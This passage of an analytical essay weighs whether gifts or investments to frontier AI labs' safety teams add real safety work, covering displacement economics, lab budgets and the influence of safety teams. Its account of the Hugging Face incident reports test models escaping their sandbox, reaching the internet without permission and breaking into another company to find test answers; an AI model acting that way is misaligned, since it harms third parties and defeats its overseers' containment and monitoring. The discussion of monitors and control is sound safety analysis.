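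Nick Laing objected that Greenblatt had left out the most important danger, that the grant might have sped up the AI race. He wrote that even a 0.001% contribution to the race could make the grant strongly net negative. Greenblatt answered that 0.001% more speed in exchange for an OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade. He also said the true speed-up was probably much larger than 0.001%. Laing liked the argument, but his instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than 5% more focus would do good. He was so uncertain that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

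It is possible to work out what they would have to disagree about. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Let q be the lab's share of total catastrophic risk from AI. Let each 1% of extra alignment effort at the lab cut that share by e%, and let each 1% of extra speed in the whole field raise total risk by d%. (This d has nothing to do with displacement.) If the grant adds x% to the lab's alignment effort and y% to the field's speed, then:

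percentage cut in total risk from extra effort = q × e × x

percentage rise in total risk from extra speed = d × y

The two are equal when:

y = qex ÷ d

Suppose a lab is responsible for 30% of the risk, so q = 0.3, and x is Greenblatt's 5%. Suppose also that 1% more effort cuts the lab's share by 0.1%, and 1% more speed raises total risk by 0.5%. Then y = 0.3 × 0.1 × 5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3%. The grant does good if it speeds up the field by less than 0.3%, so it still does good even at Laing's 0.1%.

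If alignment effort is only a fifth as effective (e = 0.02), the break-even speed-up falls to 0.06%, so a 0.1% speed-up does net harm. At Greenblatt's original figure of 0.001%, the benefit still far outweighs the harm in both cases.

So the two men could agree on every fact about the grant and still reach opposite conclusions, because they had different views about e. With a 0.1% speed-up and the other numbers as before, the grant breaks even when e is about 0.033. Laing came close to making this point when he wrote that the answer depended on how much a focus on alignment achieves inside an organisation focused on capabilities, and that he would defer to people who knew more about it.

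If dangerous AI is ten years away, a 0.3% speed-up would bring it forward by about eleven days, and a 0.06% speed-up by about two. It is hard to see how anyone could know whether $30 million and a well-known funder's endorsement brought it forward by more than two days, or by more than eleven.

Greenblatt's own remarks make it harder still. He thought the cash mattered much less than the effective altruists who went to work at OpenAI, and guessed that people with such motives had brought powerful AI forward by somewhere between six months and three years. He didn't think the grant was responsible for most of them being there. But if the endorsement accounted for just 1% of their effect, that would be between two and eleven days, which is almost exactly the range in which the sign of the answer changes. (These people did safety work as well, which would raise x. Greenblatt guessed that having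 them at OpenAI was probably good on net.)

The calculation also leaves out that other labs can copy published alignment work, so the benefit may reach beyond q. But Greenblatt made up the 5% for the sake of argument, and nobody has measured how much more alignment work OpenAI did because Karnofsky was on its board. On the day of this exchange, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment. This is weak evidence that the grant worked, though one commenter took it as proof. The promise came two years after Karnofsky left the board, and there is also the question of whether OpenAI kept it.

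The evidence doesn't support calling the grant either the "best grant" or a "disaster". The clearest lesson is about its terms. The whole point of the grant was the seat, and the seat's link to the funder depended on one person, whose fiancée's brother worked at the organisation he was overseeing. When the family left to start a competitor, he had to give up the seat.

### Buying shares instead

Remmelt also listed investments. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and now a major donor to AI safety, was an early investor in DeepMind, as was Elon Musk. No well-documented figure exists for how much Tallinn invested. In 2021, he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also took part. About a year later, Anthropic raised another $580 million, of which $500 million came from FTX, the cryptocurrency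 exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, observed in 2022 that most of the $580 million had come from effective altruists and the closely related rationalist community, and that Anthropic had won them over by presenting itself as a company that cared about safety. More broadly, people worried about AI had helped start and then fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

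Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. Prominent founders can easily raise money without him, so his investing changes little. Profits from his investments let him donate more. And safety donations are more valuable if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares will be worth the most. He believes that Anthropic could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but that its founders didn't want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy.

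If Tallinn is right about that, other investors would have supplied almost all of the money he put in, which in his case is a point in favour of investing. A donor wants the gift to make a difference to the recipient, but an investor who plans to give away the profits can be content to make no difference to the company, so long as the shares go up. The $30 million given to OpenAI could not be recovered, whereas Tallinn and Moskovitz held stakes that became far more valuable in the boom in AI companies. A successful investment in a lab can therefore be a way of raising money for other causes, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the investment helps the lab's safety team.

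The argument is weaker if friendly early investors gave Anthropic something that venture capitalists couldn't. Tallinn concedes that they may have helped it recruit. Their investment, like Open Philanthropy's grant, was a sign to worried engineers that people they trusted approved of the company. Tallinn has also acknowledged that he can't give away the shares' value until he can sell them, and that the plan fails if powerful AI arrives first.

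FTX's investment in Anthropic shows that the profits may go elsewhere. FTX paid $500 million for shares that carried no votes, so it had no formal say in how Anthropic dealt with safety. The exchange collapsed in November 2022 after using its customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. In 2024, the administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's creditors.

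Investing in a company also gives people a reason to think well of it. Alexander compared AI safety to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to the same "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. An activist who owned a large stake in an oil company would find it harder to call for leaving the oil in the ground, and might not notice that the stake was the reason. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he thought owning shares would bias what he believed and said about it. He also didn't want to signal approval of its plans.

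## Does a gift to a safety team add to what the lab would have spent?

Suppose a lab plans to spend $200 million on safety next year, and a donor gives it $10 million restricted to safety. If the lab then cuts its own safety spending by $8 million, total safety spending is 200 − 8 + 10 = $202 million. The donor has paid $10 million for $2 million of extra safety work, so the displaced share, d, is 0.8. The lab can spend the $8 million it cut on anything, including a bigger training run for its next model.

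Restricting the grant doesn't prevent this, because the restriction covers only the donor's dollars. It guarantees only that the lab spends at least $10 million on safety, and the lab already planned to spend $200 million. A restricted gift of $250 million would be different, because the lab could not spend it all without exceeding its plan.

A donor can restrict the gift more narrowly. If the lab had planned to spend $1 million on a project to find hidden goals in models, and the donor gives $10 million for only that project, its budget has to grow by at least $9 million. But the lab can still cut a related project, and the same researchers could often work on either.

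The labs are growing so quickly that displacement may not look like a cut. The lab in the example might have raised its safety budget from $200 million to $300 million without the gift, but only to $292 million with it. The donor sees new staff and a budget that went up by almost half. Nobody outside the company can see that it would otherwise have approved $300 million.

Even a d of 0.8 may be optimistic. A lab that treated the gift like any other income, and spent five cents of each extra dollar on safety, would add only $500,000 of safety work. But managers don't always take back money that a team has raised for itself. Economists have often found that grants to local governments stay in the budget they were meant for, a pattern they call the "flypaper effect."

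### Displacement in foreign aid and research subsidies

No one seems to have measured how much gifts to a frontier lab replace the lab's own spending. The closest evidence comes from foreign aid and from government grants for company research.

*Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu et al., 2010) estimated that for each dollar of health aid a government received, it cut its own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. If the lab behaved like these governments, the effect of the $10 million gift on total safety spending would be somewhere between a $5.7 million increase and a $1.4 million decrease. Aid to groups outside government was associated with higher government spending on health. These estimates are shaky. *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) reanalysed the data and found no clear displacement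 after removing outlying and conflicting figures.

Research grants to companies are a closer comparison to gifts to a lab. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that a US programme's research grants to small businesses replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) compared Italian firms that narrowly won a research subsidy with firms that narrowly missed one, and found that small firms increased their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms didn't increase theirs.

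One plausible explanation for the Italian result is that small firms have good projects they can't finance, while large firms have already financed theirs. If so, a gift to a frontier lab may add little to its spending, since all three labs can raise far more money than the larger firms in that study. But governments usually favor research projects that are likely to succeed commercially, which firms are most likely to fund anyway. A donor worried about catastrophe can look for projects with less commercial value.

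### The argument from commercial equilibrium

There is also a theoretical reason to expect displacement. Safety work earns a lab money, because it protects the brand and helps prevent accidents that lead to lawsuits or regulation. A lab that wants to maximise profit will therefore spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities.

If the last million dollars in a lab's safety budget and the last million in its capabilities budget each bring in $1.5 million, the lab has no financial reason to move money between them. Suppose a donor then adds $10 million to the safety budget. The lab has already funded the most profitable safety work, so the next million might bring in only $1.4 million, while capabilities still earn $1.5 million. The lab gains by moving its own money out of safety until the two returns are equal again, which takes nearly $10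 million.

The lab stops spending on safety when spending more would no longer benefit the lab, which may be far below the level that would be best for the world. Evidence that a lab spends only a tenth of what it should on safety therefore doesn't show that a gift would help.

The same reasoning applies to safety work outside the labs if it is commercially useful to them. A donor who funds a university group to develop something that a lab would have released a few months later has mostly saved the lab some money. If the group publishes its results, the donor has saved every lab money. The labs may well spend the savings on racing faster, though this harm is probably minor while safety budgets are so small compared with their other spending. If a lab really cares about humanity and has good judgement, saving it money could even be good.

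The argument has important exceptions. Some work does a lot to prevent a catastrophe but little for profits. Research on controlling models far more capable than any that exist today might be an example, since no current customer needs it. A lab has less reason to pay for such work, so a gift would displace less of the lab's own spending. Some labs also plausibly spend more on reducing catastrophic risk than their commercial interests require.

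Who does the work also matters. A team that only wants to improve its safety scores might train away the visible symptoms of a problem and make the problem itself harder to detect. Researchers who care about preventing catastrophe may do better work than the company has an incentive to require. This is a good reason for such people to take jobs at labs, but it is a reason to donate only if the gift changes who does the work or how they do it.

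Which safety work is commercially useful also changes over time. Labs used to have little commercial reason to work on anything related to human extinction, but they have more now, especially since the recent Hugging Face incident, in which AI hacked a company. A project that only a philanthropist would have funded in 2022 may now be part of a lab's ordinary security budget. And a gift that prevents the next incident may displace the money the lab would have spent in response to it.

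Without a gift, some commercially useful safety work might not have happened, or might have happened later. Nobody at a lab can work out what an extra dollar of interpretability research will earn. Managers presumably set such budgets through habit, negotiation and the company's public promises, so they won't adjust them every time a gift arrives. The lab could take a budget cycle or two to cut its own spending in response, or cut it by less than the gift. But this is a weak basis for giving a lab $10 million, because it depends on the lab not noticing the money.

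### A formal model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) proves a displacement result in a related setting, where one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting data for safety training, with diminishing returns.

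The provider moves first and chooses how much safety data to collect. It then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Next, each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Each agency's best choice is:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k* is the safety data the agency adds, k_m is the total it wants, and n is the provider's data. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, makes the provider's data count for less because that data fits the agency's needs less well.

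Suppose an agency wants 100 units of safety. If the provider's data provides 30, the agency adds 70. If the provider improves its data to provide 50, the agency adds only 50, and the total is still 100. The total rises only once the provider contributes more than 100 units, by which point the agency adds nothing. If a donor takes the provider's place and a lab takes the agency's, the gift only replaces money the lab would have spent, until it exceeds the lab's whole planned safety budget.

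Tsoy also finds that competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little by the same standard, because bargaining gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. The provider is the company most like a frontier lab, so the model gives some support to the idea that labs underinvest in safety even when catastrophe isn't a concern.

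Subsidies do work in this model, because they lower the price of safety work instead of handing over a fixed amount of it. The total an agency wants is:

k_m = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

λ is the cost of each unit of safety data, b is how much accidents cost when safety data is lacking, A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data grows. When λ falls, k_m goes up. If the agencies are already collecting their own data, subsidising them raises total safety. If they aren't, a subsidy has to go to the provider.

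For a donor, this suggests a matching grant. Setting β to 1 for simplicity makes the amount of safety work a lab wants proportional to 1 ÷ √λ. If a donor offers to pay 5% of all safety costs at the lab that plans to spend $200 million, λ falls by 5% and the lab wants 1 ÷ √0.95 = 1.026 times as much safety work, or about $205.2 million worth. The donor pays about $10.3 million of this, and safety work grows by $5.2 million. About half of the gift replaces money the lab would have spent, whereas a lump sum of the same size would add no safety work.

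That half is unreliable as a forecast because Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and deals with smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. The model also assumes that all the agencies are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. Catastrophes probably make the lab's incentives worse, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however many people it harms.

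### How big are the labs' budgets?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy's grant of $10 million a year was nearly a third of OpenAI's spending. By 2025, OpenAI's costs had reached $34 billion, according to reported accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A $10 million grant would cover 0.03% of those costs. To cover the same share as in 2017, a donor would have to give more than $10 billion a year.

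Anthropic is on a similar scale. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck, Pfizer or Johnson & Johnson, according to a chart in the trade magazine R&D World, linked from Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). Its revenue for the same six months was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The compute expense in that title presumably overlaps with the research figure, since research uses so much computing power. These figures go out of date quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

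It is much harder to find out how much of this goes to safety. The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock offering, say that the company's legal structure reflects a commitment to AI safety, but they give no dollar figure for that commitment.

The best available figure is for computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Safety took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

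That figure is one company's estimate for one week, using its own definition of safety. It also covers only compute, and safety may take a larger or smaller share of salaries. But as a very rough calculation, if safety took 6% of all Anthropic's research and development spending, it would have received about $580 million in the first half of 2026, a rate of nearly $1.2 billion a year. At that rate, a $10 million gift would pay for about three days of safety work.

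### Counting papers and people

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure the safety share from outside the labs by counting publications up to the end of 2025: 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. It used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety rather than capabilities or something else. It then rounded each probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to show how each company's share had changed.

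The safety share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but clearly fell at Anthropic. The fall surprised the author, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Anthropic may simply have started to publish more about its products while doing as much safety research as before, a possibility the author also raises. The levels can't be compared across labs, because a blog post on a company's front page and an entry in an index of papers are different units, and a title often doesn't reveal what a piece of research is for. Publications are also an incomplete guide for donors, because labs choose what to publish, and both safety and capabilities teams keep some of their most important work private.

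Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, looks at staff numbers instead, and suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Olson calls the underlying figures a rough estimate, and any such count depends on whom it includes. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests might be doing safety work, product work or both. A headcount also doesn't show how much computing power each researcher has.

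All three measures are consistent with safety being a small part of what the labs do. But a lab could double that share at any time, so the share reflects how much the lab wants to spend on safety more than how much it can afford. A small share therefore doesn't show that safety teams are neglected or that money would go far there.

### What is holding the safety teams back?

A shortage of money at the company is the least likely reason for a safety team to lack funding, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it when it filed its prospectus. If a safety team there can't get $10 million, it is because someone has decided not to provide it. OpenAI is in a weaker position, with an operating loss of almost $21 billion in 2025, but a company that can find investors to cover that loss can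 also fund a few dozen researchers.

Computing power is a more plausible constraint. Buntz describes Anthropic and its competitors tightening limits on how much customers can use their models, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more compute than the roughly $800 billion worth it has committed to buy. A donor can't do much about this. At Anthropic's current rate, $10 million pays for a little over two hours of the company's compute. The donor could rent machines elsewhere, but a lab would be reluctant to put an unreleased model on them, and access to unreleased models was the main reason to fund an internal team. On the lab's own machines, an extra hour for safety means an hour less for training or paying customers, and managers have to agree to that whether or not a donor covers the bill.

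Berger and Oehlsen found that skilled people are also scarce. A gift might let a lab make a researcher a better offer, but the labs can already outbid nearly everyone. The person they hire is also likely to be working on safety already, perhaps at a nonprofit that can't match the salary. In that case, the hire doesn't increase the number of safety researchers in the field.

The remaining possible constraint is managers' willingness to give safety teams compute, staff and permission to act. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more difficulty than those elsewhere in getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand and could reflect a few bad experiences. But Google has plenty of money, so if the reports are right, something else must be limiting these researchers. Anthropic expects its measurements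 to change if the labs coordinated on slowing down. That makes sense if competition strongly influences how it divides its compute, and a donation does not reduce competition.

A lab's managers can usually pay for the safety work they want done, so a gift for that work may add little to what the lab would have spent. If they don't want the work done, a gift may not get the team the chips it needs or get the results into a product.

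### When could a gift still add something?

It seems reasonable to guess that at least 90% of an ordinary restricted grant to one of the three labs in late 2026 would replace money the lab would have spent on safety anyway. The evidence from other fields is too mixed to give a precise number, but the labs have almost every feature that makes displacement likely. At 90%, a $10 million grant adds only $1 million of safety work. Ignoring any side effects, that work would need to be ten times as valuable per dollar as an outside group's work for the grant to do as much good as one to that group, assuming a grant to the group displaces nothing.

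The most promising gifts pay for work that a lab is willing to host but wouldn't fund, and that has no close substitute in its existing plans. For instance, a lab might let university researchers run experiments on an unreleased model if someone else covers their salaries. The donor should ask for evidence that the lab considered the project and turned it down, and should find out why. A lack of budget would be hard to believe from a company with $131 billion. It would be much more encouraging if the lab declined because it didn't think the work would help its product, provided that it will still supply the compute.

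A donor could also pay only for safety work above some baseline. The baseline would be hard to choose, because a lab that expects a matching grant has a reason to understate its plans. Published figures would help. If Anthropic kept reporting the share of research compute that it uses for safety, a donor could offer money only when the share rose above 6%. But on the rough figures above, one more percentage point of research spending would cost about $195 million a year, and $10 million would cover around a twentieth of that. That seems unlikely to change Anthropic's decision unless the company was already close to spending more on safety.

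Timing may matter more than the design of the grant. Donations displace the least of a lab's own spending when the lab is short of cash, and OpenAI in 2017 was much closer to that than any of the three labs is now. That could happen again if investors lost confidence in AI. A lab with OpenAI's losses would then have to make deep cuts, and research with no commercial use would be an obvious place to start. A donor who had kept some money in reserve could then keep together a good safety team that the lab would otherwise have let go, although at that point it might be better to hire the team away.

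## Do safety teams change what their companies do?

If a gift adds safety work at a lab, the value of that work depends on what the company does with it. A safety team can produce knowledge, for example by showing that a training method makes models deceptive. It can improve a product, so that a model cheats less often or refuses to help design a pathogen. It can also stop a dangerous decision, such as releasing a model too early or testing it without proper monitoring.

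Companies have commercial reasons to want knowledge and better products. Stopping a decision usually delays the company or costs it money, so a safety team needs real influence to do it. Much of the argument for paying insiders depends on their being able to stop decisions, because outsiders find this very hard.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it.

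For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They all said the team never got anything close to 20%. It had to rely on the company's ordinary budget for computing power, which managers reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team got around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

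The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team getting 1% or 2% was on schedule. OpenAI closed the team before clarifying which it meant.

Even on a generous reading, OpenAI promised less than it seemed to, because the pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had quadrupled by the end of the four years, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 5% of the new total.

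The team still produced some findings. In December 2023, it published experiments in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one. The stronger model did better than its supervisor, which gave some hope that people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

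Most of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the team had struggled to get computing power from the start. If the majority are right, the team's resources depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues, which a donor can't buy.

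Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike's criticisms by calling for rigorous testing and a closer connection between safety work and the models under development. Reasonable people could prefer that to more speculative research on superintelligence. But that preference doesn't explain why OpenAI made the team such a specific promise and then refused its requests.

### Teams that don't last

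OpenAI has reorganised its safety work many times since. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he expected to have more impact at a nonprofit, where he could publish freely. OpenAI offered to support his new work. OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

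Later in 2026, OpenAI put its remaining safety teams under the same executive as its research teams, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* describes his departure as the latest of several by the company's safety leaders.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the merger would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. It also cites critics who say that a team reporting to the head of research has less power to delay a launch than one that reports separately. Both could be right, because working more closely with research should help a safety team improve models, but losing independence should make it less able to stop their release.

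A team's work can also continue after the team is disbanded. OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment staff, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Fortune (2024) lists eight other researchers who left around that time, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Leike continued similar research at Anthropic, so the field lost less than OpenAI did.

A three-year grant restricted to one of these teams, like the one Open Philanthropy might have made to a safety team in 2017, would have had more than two years left when Superalignment closed and more than one when Mission Alignment did.

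### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. No human had told them to. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

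Warning signs had appeared weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating in ways they shouldn't and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the May findings were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

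OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors that could have helped. They read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI used them on many large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because staff had improved the monitors after the incident, when they knew what to look for.

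OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI's safety research had produced useful knowledge and made its products safer, but the company then ran a dangerous test without using most of that knowledge. More money for research on monitoring would have done little to change that, although money for running monitors on more of the company's work might have helped.

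OpenAI's next actions are the best public evidence that safety concerns can stop work there. It paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and made monitoring compulsory whenever its most capable models use software tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says these steps caused significant cost and delay.

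It's unclear how much credit the safety team deserves. Lawyers, customers and security engineers would all have had reasons to demand changes after a public break-in. A team that can win changes only after an accident is also of limited use against a catastrophe, which might not leave a second chance.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records and publish their own 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the weeks of most interest to a donor who wants to know whether insiders' warnings get through, since someone inside the company first saw signs of the problem in late May.

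### Three firings and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings.

Korbak says a manager told him, but never put in writing, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports her explanation that OpenAI had given her access to the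 inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each did so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI hasn't published details of the alleged violations.

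Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fired the three researchers for mishandling secrets or for their criticism. A company has the right to fire people who mishandle secrets, but one that wanted to get rid of critics would probably give the same reason. The effect on everyone else may be much the same either way. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said that colleagues had become afraid to speak up. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. According to the memo, the company strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. If METR still has good access to OpenAI in a year, that will count in the company's favour.

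David Robinson quit at almost the same time, after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He wanted AI labs to operate more like nuclear power plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

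Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying his former colleagues are smart, work hard and "try to make good choices". This makes his criticism more worrying for a donor, because adding more good people to the team wouldn't obviously solve the problem he describes.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has had fewer public disputes about safety, and outsiders know much less about how its safety team affects decisions. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan gave no headcount, but wrote that the company's main team working on existential risk had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which means it had almost doubled.

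Google's safety team has published tests for dangerous capabilities and Gemma Scope, a free collection of tools for studying what happens inside Google's open models. Researchers anywhere can use these, whether or not Google does.

Little evidence shows whether safety teams affect release decisions. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available several weeks before publishing its model card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. Google called the release experimental and may have done the tests beforehand, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the results had affected the decision.

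Along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, Google took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Letting in an outside evaluator is a good sign, and safety staff may have argued for it, but it doesn't show that they could delay a product Google wanted to sell. Second-hand reports of DeepMind safety researchers struggling to get resources or permission to publish suggest they might find that difficult.

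### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had the clearest rule of the three labs for pausing its own work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

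Anthropic never announced a pause under this rule, but the policy affected its products. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and biological misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. GovAI also notes that such company frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Safety staff at a lab may rarely have a bigger effect than this, and it depended on other people to turn voluntary policy into law.

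On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies more on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review and recommendations for the industry. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May, according to its own list.

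This change doesn't prove that Anthropic's safety staff lost an argument, because someone who worried a lot about catastrophe could support dropping the pledge if a pause would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But a commitment like this is most useful when keeping it would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic removed it because the sacrifice looked too large. A donor who had funded the team in 2023 because of the pledge would have lost an important part of what they were paying for.

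### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's safety team can still assess the risks of the company's models, as its risk reports show. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

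METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a revised version during the review, in March 2026, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match. By August, Anthropic was publishing a 186-page report that covered misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

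The August report included some embarrassing material. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists sections on training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A team that could publish this has some influence over what the company tells the public.

But the 2025 report assessed models that Anthropic had already released, so it came too late to delay them.

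A report could still influence later decisions, because managers who know that outside reviewers will see the evidence have a reason to be careful. But Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, so it is freer than before to carry on after a worrying report. As far as outsiders can tell, the team has been much better at assessing the models' safety than at making the company wait for it to improve.

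### Does the research make models behave better?

Lab safety research has had some technical successes. The best established is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more of the kind people prefer. This makes models better at following instructions and less likely to give harmful answers. All three labs have used some form of it.

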